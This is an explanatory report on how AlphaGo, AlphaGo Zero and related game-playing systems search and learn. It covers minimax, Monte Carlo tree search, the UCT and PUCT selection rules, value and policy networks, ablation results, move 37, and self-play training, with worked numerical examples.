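# AlphaGo, AlphaStar and other game-playing reinforcement learning systems: how they search, how they learn, and what can be known about how they plan

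## What must a program do to play Go, chess or StarCraft well?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. It was built by DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, and in Seoul in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind later built AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned without human games, MuZero, which also learned without being given the rules, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Programmers outside DeepMind have since written similar open-source programs, including the Go program KataGo. These are all reinforcement learning systems, which means they improve by playing and adjusting to the results. All except AlphaStar also search possible continuations before each move.

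Go has few rules. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, a connected group of stones with no empty point beside it comes off the board, and the player with more territory at the end wins. Go and chess are both deterministic games of perfect information, meaning that chance plays no part and each player sees the whole position. In StarCraft, each player sees only part of the map, which changes the problem a good deal.

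### The game tree

A game tree shows every way a game can continue from the present position. That position is a point called the root, with a line leading from it for every legal move. Each resulting position has a line for every legal reply, and so on until every game has ended. Each finished game has a result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

In principle this tree settles what to play. Work backwards from the finished games. At each position the player to move picks the continuation with the best result for that player, and this result becomes the value of the position. The name for the procedure is minimax search. If v*(s) stands for the value of position s for the player to move, then v*(s) is the actual result where the game is over, and everywhere else

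v*(s) = the largest −v*(s′) over all positions s′ that one move can reach.

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Suppose a player can choose between two moves. After the first, the opponent has ten replies, nine that lose and one that wins. The second leads to a draw whatever the opponent does. Minimax gives the first move −1 and the second 0, so the player should take the draw. The nine losing replies don't affect the first move's score, because a perfect opponent would not choose them.

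Chess and Go have too many possible sequences of moves for any computer to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts chess at about 35 legal moves per position over a game of about 80 moves, and Go at about 250 over 150. That gives 35⁸⁰ sequences for chess, roughly 10¹²³, and 250¹⁵⁰ for Go, roughly 10³⁶⁰. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) gives different estimates, about 200 moves per turn over 300 turns for Go and 37 over 57 for chess, but these trees are also too large to search. Many sequences lead to the same position, which saves some work, but Go still has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, as DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2026) points out in *From games to biology and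 beyond*.

### Cutting depth and breadth

Silver and colleagues describe two ways to make the tree manageable. The first is to reduce its depth. The program stops at a position long before the end of the game and uses an estimate of that position's value in place of everything below it. The second is to reduce its breadth with a policy, a rule that gives each legal action in a position a probability of being played. A program with a decent policy can search only the few moves it favours. These savings multiply with depth, so if a program can rule out half the moves at every level, a search 20 moves deep needs about a millionth of the work.

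Chess programs had long relied on the value estimate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading chess program that did not yet use a neural network. Stockfish turned a position into a list of features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, then multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so a small extra search first played out any pending captures and checks. Stockfish used these estimates in a minimax search with alpha–beta pruning, which skips any branch that cannot affect the decision. In the example with ten replies, if the search has already found the move that leads to a draw, it can abandon the other move as soon as it finds the one winning reply, without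 examining the remaining nine.

This approach failed in Go, only partly because of the size of the search tree. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Rémi Coulom (2006), who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, observes that Go on the small 9-by-9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, yet chess techniques could not produce a program stronger than experienced humans. Programs lacked a good estimate of a position's value. Go positions seldom become quiet, so there is no safe place to stop the search. Counting material, which works well in chess, is of little use, and a stone from the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best handwritten evaluation rules for Go judged positions at the level of a beginner.

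### Learning a value and a policy

If people cannot write down a good value estimate or a good policy, a program may be able to learn them. The systems in this report store what they learn in neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable weights. Given a position, a policy network outputs a policy, and a value network outputs the expected result as a number from −1 to +1.

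Supervised learning adjusts the weights using examples paired with the right answer. For a policy network, these might be positions from expert games, each paired with the expert's move, and training raises the probability the network gives that move. In reinforcement learning, the program has no right answers to copy. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. AlphaGo's reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This reward does not show which of the program's hundred or so moves contributed to the result, so learning which moves help takes a great many games. The program can generate these games through self-play, in which it plays against itself or its earlier versions.

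"Value" can mean two things. The quantity v* above is the result under perfect play. A program can use its own games to measure the average result when both sides follow a particular policy, but that policy makes mistakes. AlphaGo's designers trained their value network to estimate this average and used it to approximate v*. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how well the policy plays.

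Researchers compare players on the Elo scale, which uses the difference between two ratings to predict the result. A player who leads by D points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. A lead of 230 points thus means winning about 79% of games, which Silver and colleagues equate with roughly one amateur rank in Go. Frequent draws in top-level chess compress the scale, so a 100-point lead there does not mean quite the same as in Go. Because Elo gives each player a single number, it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

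### Monte Carlo tree search before neural networks

Before any of this learning worked well in Go, programmers found a way to judge positions without an evaluation rule. From a given position, the computer plays both sides more or less at random until the game ends, and it repeats this thousands of times. Each of these fast games is called a rollout, and their average result serves as the value of the position. On its own, the method gave weak amateur play. The ten-reply example shows why. A random opponent finds the winning reply only one time in ten, so rollouts would score the losing move at about +0.8 and the drawing move at 0, and the program would choose the losing move.

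The randomness is useful, though. Gelly and colleagues explain that a fixed playing rule that errs in a tenth of positions will repeat the same errors in every rollout, while some random variation averages out part of the error. The variation also helps distinguish positions that almost any sensible play wins from positions that require one exact sequence.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) corrects the main flaw of rollouts by growing a tree as it runs them. It runs one simulation at a time, each in four steps. Selection starts at the root and follows the tree downwards, choosing the move with the best score so far at each position. When the path leaves the stored tree, expansion adds a new position. A rollout from there produces a result. Backup then uses this result to update the visit count and average result of every move on the path. In the ten-reply example, the opponent's one good reply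 soon has the best average, so later simulations follow it increasingly often, and the losing move's average sinks from +0.8 towards −1.

If the selection step always picks the move with the best average result, the search may never return to a good move whose first few rollouts happened to go badly. Earlier programs permanently deleted such moves. Coulom objected that a move can look poor until the search finds a strong follow-up. In Crazy Stone, he gave each move a share of simulations that grew with its estimated chance of being better than the current best move, and never let that share fall to zero.

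In the same year Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took their answer from the mathematics of slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best (exploitation) and machines that might turn out to be better (exploration). Their algorithm, UCT, treats each position in the tree as such a gambler. In the form usual for games, it selects the move a with the highest

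Q(a) + c × √(ln N / n(a)),

where Q(a) is the move's average result, n(a) its visit count, N the number of visits to the position and c a constant. Say a position has had 100 visits, 80 for a move with average +0.10 and 20 for a move with average −0.10, and c is 1. Since √(ln 100 / 80) is 0.24 and √(ln 100 / 20) is 0.48, the first move scores 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34 and the second −0.10 + 0.48 = 0.38. The weaker-looking move gets the next simulation. If its average stays at −0.10, it gets four in all before the first move takes over again.

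Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, as simulations accumulate, the probability of UCT choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero. They tested it on artificial game trees and on a problem about steering a sailing boat, but not on Go. On the artificial trees, UCT found the right move after about as many steps as alpha–beta search, while plain rollouts without selective search kept a substantial error rate. The number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as the square root of the size of the whole tree. At that rate, Go would need about 10¹⁸⁰ simulations, so the proof does not guarantee a good move from any search that a real computer can finish. MoGo, one of the strongest Go programs of the period, also departed from the theory. It shared statistics between related positions and played best with the exploration constant set to zero.

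A program must also choose how to pass values up the tree, a step called backup. Coulom compared methods on 1,500 positions from self-play games, using a longer search as the reference. After 128 simulations, averaging all results undervalued a position by about 3 points of Go score, while taking the value of the best-looking move overvalued it by 37, because with so few rollouts the best-looking move is usually the luckiest. After 262,144 simulations, both errors were below one point, and taking the best move's value was slightly more accurate than averaging. Crazy Stone used a blend of the two methods.

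The early results were modest. Crazy Stone won a 9-by-9 tournament, but Coulom thought luck was probably a main factor. Against the conventional program GNU Go, it won only 36% of its games, even with 16 minutes per game to GNU Go's roughly 22 seconds. Crazy Stone judged the whole board better than GNU Go but lost to deep tactics. Coulom doubted that this kind of whole-board search was reasonable on a 19-by-19 board.

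He was too pessimistic on that point. Amateur Go ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades. Before MCTS, the best conventional programs were ranked 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. By 2012 the MCTS program Zen had reached 4 dan, within the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. Gelly and colleagues called this human-master level, which is generous because the programs had beaten professionals on the full board only with handicaps of six or more extra stones. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) still rated programs far below the best humans.

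Rollouts were the weak point, because a search can only be as good as the results it averages, and Silver and colleagues note that rollouts often evaluate Go positions inaccurately. Using stronger players for the rollouts did not reliably help, since they are slower and, if they are also more predictable, repeat their own mistakes. Programs also narrowed the search with policies learned from expert games, but these policies were shallow pattern-matchers. AlphaGo replaced them with deep neural networks and added a value network alongside the rollouts.

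### StarCraft and hidden information

In StarCraft II two players gather resources, build armies and fight, both acting at once and in real time. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so the game has hidden information, as poker does. A tree search lacks a definite root because the player does not know which position the game is in, and a good move has to work against many possible enemy armies. The number of possible actions at each moment is also far larger than in Go. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári described Monte Carlo simulation as one of the few feasible ways to plan in real-time strategy games. AlphaStar's networks instead choose actions directly.

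### The systems

AlphaGo Fan, Lee and Master are successive versions of AlphaGo, the first two named after the professionals they beat, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, the first version trained without human games and with no knowledge of Go beyond its rules. In the table, "rules given" means that the program has an exact simulator it can use to work out the position that follows a move.

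| System | Date | Game | Human games in training? | Rules given? | Tree search in play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Go | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) | No | Yes | Yes |
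| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II | Yes | No, it learns by playing the real game | No |
| MuZero | 2019 | Go, chess, shogi, Atari video games | No | No, it learns its own model of the game | Yes |
| KataGo | 2019 | Go | No | Yes | Yes |

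## How does AlphaGo choose a move?

AlphaGo uses the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier Go programs but guides it much better. For the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, Silver and colleagues trained four models: a policy network that predicts human moves, a faster but much cruder policy for rollouts, another policy network that improved through self-play, and a value network. The search uses all of them during a game except the self-play policy network, which only generated the games used to train the value network.

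### Two policies learned from human games

The first policy network learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games on KGS, with players ranked 6 to 9 dan. DeepMind set aside a million positions for testing and used the rest for supervised learning. If σ stands for the network's weights, s for the position and a for the human's move, each adjustment to the weights is proportional to

∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ,

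which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the log of that move's probability fastest. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel.

The network is convolutional, a design that came from image recognition. It treats the board as a 19-by-19 image and applies the same small pattern detectors, called filters, at every point. The first layer's filters cover 5-by-5 areas of the board. In each of the next eleven layers, filters are applied to 3-by-3 areas of the previous layer's output, so each layer combines information from a larger part of the board. A thirteenth layer turns the result into a probability for each move.

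The network's input has 48 numbers for each point on the board. Besides the positions of the stones, they include how many empty points surround a group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a "ladder" (a forced chase that can run right across the board) would succeed. Some human knowledge of Go therefore entered through the input as well as through the games. This extra information improved prediction only slightly. The network's first choice matched the human's move in 57.0% of test positions with the full input and in 55.7% with only the stones and recent moves. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.

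The network that scored 57.0% was too slow to use in a match. It had 256 filters per layer and averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match version had 192 filters per layer, used one orientation, and predicted 55.4% of moves in 4.8 milliseconds. With no search, the slower network won 69% of its games against the match network. When each guided AlphaGo's search, the slower one won only 5%, presumably because its search evaluated far fewer positions.

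The policy network is too slow for rollouts. Silver and colleagues report that it typically takes 3 milliseconds per move, so a rollout of 200 moves would take more than half a second. AlphaGo uses a faster rollout policy, which takes 2 microseconds per move and finishes the same 200 moves in less than half a millisecond. This policy checks small patterns, such as the 3-by-3 area around a possible move and a 12-point diamond around the opponent's last move, adds up the learned weights of the patterns that match, and converts the totals to probabilities. It learned from 8 million positions on Tygem, another Go server, and predicts only 24.2% of expert moves.

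### Learning from wins

A network that predicts strong amateurs' moves will also copy their mistakes. To train for winning instead, DeepMind had a copy of the policy network play against earlier versions of itself, picked at random from a growing pool. Facing varied opponents kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version.

After each game, training made every move the network had played more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. With ρ for the weights of this network and z for the result, +1 or −1, the adjustment for a move a in position s is proportional to

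z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ.

This is the same formula as before multiplied by the game's result, z, so a loss counts against the good moves in a game as well as the bad ones. DeepMind later repeated the training with z replaced by z minus the value network's estimate for the position, which helped slightly. With this change, a win affects the weights very little if the position was already winning and a lot if it was bad.

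The refinement took one day on 50 GPUs and used 10,000 rounds of 128 games, or 1.28 million games in total. The refined network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without running any simulations. Pachi is an open-source MCTS program, ranked 2 dan on KGS, and it ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

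### Why the value network needed 30 million separate games

The value network has nearly the same layers as the policy networks. Training reduces the average squared difference between its estimate and the actual result.

DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games from KGS. Its error fell to 0.19 on the training positions but stayed at 0.37 on the test positions. The network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, a failure known as overfitting. The 29.4 million positions in the KGS collection came from only 160,000 games, so in effect they held only 160,000 independent results. Each game has about 184 positions, and successive positions differ by one stone while sharing the same result. A network that recognises a game from a distinctive arrangement of stones can therefore give the correct result for all of its positions.

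The remedy was to take only one position from each game, which meant generating 30 million games. The human-trained policy network played the opening moves of each game, up to a randomly chosen point between move 1 and move 450. The program then played one legal move completely at random, and the self-play policy network played both sides to the end. Only the position just after the random move went into the training set, together with the game's final result. The human-style opening and the random move made the positions more varied. Because only the self-play network played after the stored position, the result was a fair sample of how that network's games turn out from there.

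After a week of training on this collection, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions. The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. This is stronger evidence of progress than the fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234, which is a little misleading because the two figures come from different kinds of games.

Separate games also turned out not to be the only cure. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes a later network that learned from complete KGS games with hardly any overfitting, with errors of 0.177 in training and 0.185 in testing. That network predicted both the human's move and the result, and its designers gave the result only a hundredth of the weight in training. (The later paper divides its squared errors by four and the 2016 paper states no scale, so it is safer to compare the gaps than the errors themselves.)

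Silver and colleagues compared the value network with rollouts on positions from expert games. A single evaluation by the network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 rollouts with the fast policy, at every stage of the game. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the policy network trained by self-play, and used 15,000 times less computation.

### One simulation

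AlphaGo's simulations follow the four steps of Monte Carlo tree search, but each move in the tree has a prior P as well as its visit count N and average value Q.

At each position on the way down, selection takes the move with the highest sum of average value and exploration bonus.

In the expansion step, AlphaGo adds a new position to the tree once the move leading to it has had about 40 visits. It adjusts this threshold so that positions aren't added faster than the policy network can process them. The human-trained policy network processes each new position once, and its probabilities become the priors for the moves there. Until those are ready, a simpler pattern-based policy supplies temporary priors.

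Evaluation scores the position at the end of the path in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and one rollout with the fast policy gives a result z of +1 or −1. AlphaGo combines them as

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z,

with λ set to 0.5. If the value network outputs +0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, V is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. A single rollout is very noisy, but the noise averages out as more simulations pass through the same moves.

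The backup step updates the visit counts along the path and includes V in the averages, switching its sign at every level as in minimax search. Suppose a path ends just after Black's move and the position is worth +0.3 to White, who plays next. This value counts as −0.3 for Black's move and +0.3 for the White move before it.

AlphaGo runs many simulations in parallel, 40 at a time on the single-machine version. They all use the same numbers to choose moves, so they would otherwise all follow the same path. To prevent this, AlphaGo temporarily records three extra losses on each move along a simulation's path while that simulation is running, which steers other simulations toward different moves. It removes these losses when the real result arrives.

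### The PUCT rule

The bonus in the selection step decides how AlphaGo divides its effort. The name of the rule is PUCT, and *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* writes the bonus for move a in position s as

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all moves b in the position, so the square root is of the total number of visits. The constant c sets the level of exploration. The search takes the move with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a).

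If a position has three moves and ten visits so far, and c is 1.5, the bonus for move A is 1.5 × 0.6 × √10 / 7, or about 0.41.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

C gets the next simulation despite having the lowest prior, because its one visit returned 0.50. Suppose the new simulation returns −0.3. C's average falls to (0.50 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.10, and its bonus also falls because it now has two visits. The scores become 0.53 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.27 for C, so the following simulation goes to B.

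A larger constant makes the search follow the policy network's priors for longer before the measured values outweigh them. AlphaGo used a constant of 5 in the Fan Hui match. With that value, the original scores would be 1.46 for A, 1.39 for B and 1.29 for C, and the search would have visited A, the move with the highest prior.

The averages eventually outweigh the bonuses, because a move's bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to its visits. Suppose that in the example with c at 1.5, the averages settled at 0.10 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C. B would overtake A in visits after roughly 90 simulations in total, although A's prior is twice as high.

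The older UCT rule doesn't use a prior from a policy network. Its bonus for an unvisited move is infinite, so it tries every legal move once before trying any twice. In Go, this quickly uses up the search's simulations. PUCT gives an unvisited move a finite bonus in proportion to its prior, so the search can put off moves with very low priors and may never try them. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, did against Garry Kasparov.

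### From visit counts to a move

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is more reliable than choosing the move with the highest average value, because an average over few visits can be high by chance. After the first ten simulations in the example, C had the highest average from a single visit. A move can collect many visits only if its average stays high over repeated visits, or if its prior is high and the search is short. If the most-visited move doesn't also have the highest average, AlphaGo searches longer before choosing.

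The program then keeps the part of the tree below the move it has played and discards the rest. It continues searching while the opponent thinks, so it has often done some of the search for its next turn before the opponent replies. AlphaGo resigns if its best move has an average value below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

### Removing the parts one at a time

Silver and colleagues used ablation, removing parts of AlphaGo to measure what each contributes. Every variant ran on the same machine with five seconds per move. In variants without a policy network, all the priors came from the pattern-based policy that normally supplies only temporary ones.

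| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, with no search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

The version of AlphaGo that weighted the value network and rollouts equally won at least 95% of its games against the other variants. With only the value network to evaluate positions, AlphaGo still rated above Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs in the tournament with a rating of 1,929, and won 74% of its games against it. Earlier strong programs of the MCTS era had all used rollouts.

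The table also shows that, with the policy network in place, the variant that used only rollouts was stronger than the one that used only the value network, and won 61% of the games between them. This is surprising because the value network had predicted winners more accurately than 100 rollouts. One likely reason is that a long search averages far more than 100 rollouts, which removes most of their noise, whereas the value network's errors tend to recur in similar positions throughout the tree.

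Silver and colleagues attribute the success of combining the value network with rollouts to their different strengths. The value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players, while a rollout exactly scores a finished game between weak players. Where their errors differ, an average of the two should be more accurate than either alone. This benefit was specific to the networks of 2015 and not inherent to Go, since AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and became much stronger.

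Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points, compared with 713 for the rollouts and 474 for the value network. These losses don't show how much each part contributes on its own, because the parts depend on one another. For example, the rollout-only variant rates above the value-only variant when both use the policy network, but below it when neither does.

The full program won 494 of 495 games without handicap against other Go programs. A version spread over many machines won all five formal games against Fan Hui. It lost two of their five informal games, which allowed less time per move.

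### Why the weaker policy made the better prior

DeepMind found that AlphaGo played better with priors from the human-trained policy network than with those from the self-play network, even though the self-play network beat the human-trained one in four games out of five. The value network, however, worked better when it learned from games played by the self-play network.

Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. This would matter because PUCT gives each move a bonus proportional to the probability the network assigns it. Suppose the best move in a position is each network's second choice. A human-trained network might give its first choice a probability of 0.5 and the best move 0.2, while a network trained only to win might give them 0.98 and 0.005. The best move's bonus is then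 40 times smaller with the second network, and the search may take a very long time to reach it. A policy that plays without search loses little by ignoring its second choice, but a search needs several moves worth checking. The explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues introduce it with the word "presumably", and none of their ablations tests it.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol astonished the commentators. Google announced after the match that, according to its data, a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. A policy network trained on human games produces this kind of number, so the move probably had a prior of about 0.0001. Without search, AlphaGo would almost certainly have played something else.

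The PUCT formula shows how a search can reach such an unlikely move. Suppose an unvisited move counts as having an average value of 0, every other move averages +0.1, and the formula's constant is 5, as published for AlphaGo. The unlikely move's bonus grows with the square root of the total visits, and the search first simulates it after about 58,000 visits. If the other moves averaged 0, it would take about 10,000. Either total is feasible, since each of the single-machine version's 40 search threads could play about 1,000 rollouts per second on an empty board, and the version that played Lee ran on many machines.

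The formula doesn't require a very high average value to overcome such a low prior, although Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had one. Suppose the move and a rival with a prior of 0.5 have had 50,000 visits each. The rival's bonus is then only 0.016, so the unlikely move matches it if its average value is higher by that amount, which is less than one percentage point in the chance of winning. A low prior delays the discovery of a move far more than it penalises the move afterwards. These figures only illustrate the rule, because AlphaGo also rescaled the network's probabilities before using them as priors, and the settings for the Lee match may have differed.

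Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine, but that the move changed his mind and AlphaGo was surely creative. The page also says the move helped win the game. AlphaGo did win, but a single victory cannot show how much one move contributed.

It is still unclear why the search selected move 37. Silver and colleagues published the priors, average values and visit shares for a position from one of the Fan Hui games, but Google's account of move 37 includes only the 1 in 10,000 figure. The 2016 paper's networks can't explain the choice either, because AlphaGo Lee's were larger and its value network had learned from games that AlphaGo played with search. That value network may have rated the position highly as soon as the stone was on the board, or the move may have received an ordinary value at first and gained its lead only after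 the search had followed the game much further.

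## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn from games against themselves?

AlphaGo took its priors from a network trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero's network began with random weights and learned only from games that the program played against itself.

AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from games played with search. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the search also supplies the moves that the network learns to predict.

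### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero uses one network instead of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. Given a position s, it outputs a probability p for each move and a value v for the position. The input has 17 numbers for each point on the board. Eight mark the player's own stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the opponent's stones, and one gives the colour to play. The network needs the earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, and it needs the colour because White receives extra points for moving second. DeepMind dropped AlphaGo's hand-designed inputs, such as those for ladders.

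Most of the network consists of residual blocks. Each block contains two convolutional layers and adds its input to their output, so the layers only have to learn a correction to that input. This makes very deep networks easier to train. The first version of AlphaGo Zero had 20 blocks.

The search still selects moves with the PUCT rule but no longer uses rollouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program immediately adds it to the tree and runs the network on it once to get the priors and the value.

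### The training loop

At each turn of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations. It converts the visit counts into search probabilities, π, and uses them to choose a move. When the game ends, the program stores every position with its search probabilities and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won the game and −1 if that player lost.

Meanwhile, a separate process draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The adjusted network can then guide the searches in new games, and those searches produce the next targets.

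*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes the loop as a form of policy iteration, a long-established reinforcement learning method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position, and policy improvement uses those estimates to make a better policy. In AlphaGo Zero, search improves the policy because it looks several moves ahead and so usually finds better moves than the network proposes. The results of games played with search are used to evaluate the policy. The network then learns to predict both the search's move choices and the game results, though only approximately.

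The gains depend on using the improved network in later searches. In an earlier project on Atari games, researchers had also trained networks to copy a tree search, but their search never used the trained networks, so a better network did not lead to better training targets.

### The loss function and an example

Training reduces a single number called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

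The first term is the squared error of the value. The second, summed over all moves a, is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search probabilities. The third term penalises large weights to discourage overfitting, where θ stands for the network's weights and c is 0.0001.

Suppose a search makes 100 visits to three moves, divided 80, 15 and 5. The search probabilities are then 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the network had given these moves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the policy part of the loss is

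−(0.80 × ln 0.5 + 0.15 × ln 0.3 + 0.05 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

Even with a perfect match, this part of the loss cannot fall below 0.61, because the target spreads its probability over three moves. The network computes a raw score for each move and then converts the scores to probabilities. Training raises or lowers each score in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, target minus prediction. Here the gaps are +0.30 for the first move and −0.15 for each of the other two.

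Suppose also that the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The value part of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, which brings the total to about 1.46 before the penalty on the weights. The estimate of 0.2 may still have been right. If players win 60% of games from positions like this one, the average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and 0.2 is the estimate with the smallest average squared error.

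AlphaGo's self-play training made every move in a game more or less likely depending on who won. AlphaGo Zero uses the game's result only to train its value prediction. It trains its move probabilities to match the search's output in each position, so a strong move in a lost game still counts as a good example.

AlphaGo Zero learned from whole games without the overfitting that had affected AlphaGo's first value network, probably in part because it had so many games. In its first run, self-play produced nearly a billion positions, at roughly 200 moves per game. The network processed about 1.4 billion training examples, so it trained on each position only once or twice on average.

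### Keeping the games varied and the training stable

If the program always played its most-visited move, many of its games would be nearly identical. To vary them, AlphaGo Zero makes each move's search probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is a temperature. For the first 30 moves of each game, τ is 1 and the program picks moves in proportion to their visits. In the example above, it would pick a move other than the most-visited one 20% of the time. After the first 30 moves, τ is close to zero and the program plays the most-visited move.

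Temperature cannot help with a good move that the search never tries. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root:

P(a) = 0.75 × p(a) + 0.25 × η(a).

The noise η is a random set of probabilities that puts most of its weight on a few moves. If the network gives a move 0.001 and the noise gives it 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.05, and the search will probably examine it. A bad move soon gets a poor average value, so the search can still reject it.

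A new network might also be worse than the old one and fill the training data with poor games. After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind's system tested the latest network in 400 games against the best one so far. The new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of those games. An equally strong network would pass this test about 2% of the time.

To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigns games that look lost. But if the network wrongly rated a type of position as lost, the program would resign every time and never collect the results that could correct the error. AlphaGo Zero therefore plays 10% of games to the end and uses them to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations give up a game the program could have won.

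Earlier research had reported that self-play could make a program cycle through the same strategies or forget what it had learned. DeepMind saw neither problem in AlphaGo Zero's training, although its ratings mostly came from games between versions of the same program.

### The knowledge that was still built in

AlphaGo Zero received the exact rules of Go, including which moves are legal in each position and how to score a finished game. Its training games used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result even when players stop before settling their boundaries, and ended after at most 722 moves.

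The network's structure matched the 19-by-19 grid. Rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important, so DeepMind turned each training position into eight. During search, the program rotated or reflected each position at random before giving it to the network.

All earlier programs had followed a basic rule never to fill in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. DeepMind left out even this rule. People still made many choices that were not about Go, such as using a network design from image recognition. An automatic procedure tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, and the published training times do not include that run.

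### What the two training runs achieved

The first run produced 4.9 million games in three days. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, so one machine playing one game at a time would have needed about 12 years. Training was this short because many machines worked in parallel.

By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it played 100 games against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match and won them all. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

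DeepMind then started again from random weights with 40 blocks instead of 20 and trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but began with human games. The match doesn't show how much the human games mattered, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and rollouts.

For a more direct comparison, DeepMind took a network of the same design as the one in the three-day run and trained it on the KGS games. This human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, against 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play program overtook the human-trained one in playing strength within 24 hours, so predicting human moves and choosing good moves are evidently different skills. The self-play network also had far more games to learn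 from.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* suggests that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. Its lower score at predicting professional moves is weak evidence for this, because any player stronger than the professionals will disagree with them where they make mistakes. The larger, stronger network from the 40-day run matched 51.3% of professional moves, so it was, if anything, slightly closer to human play than the weaker version.

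According to the paper's text, the human-trained network better predicted who won the professional games, but the paper's table of results gives that network the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

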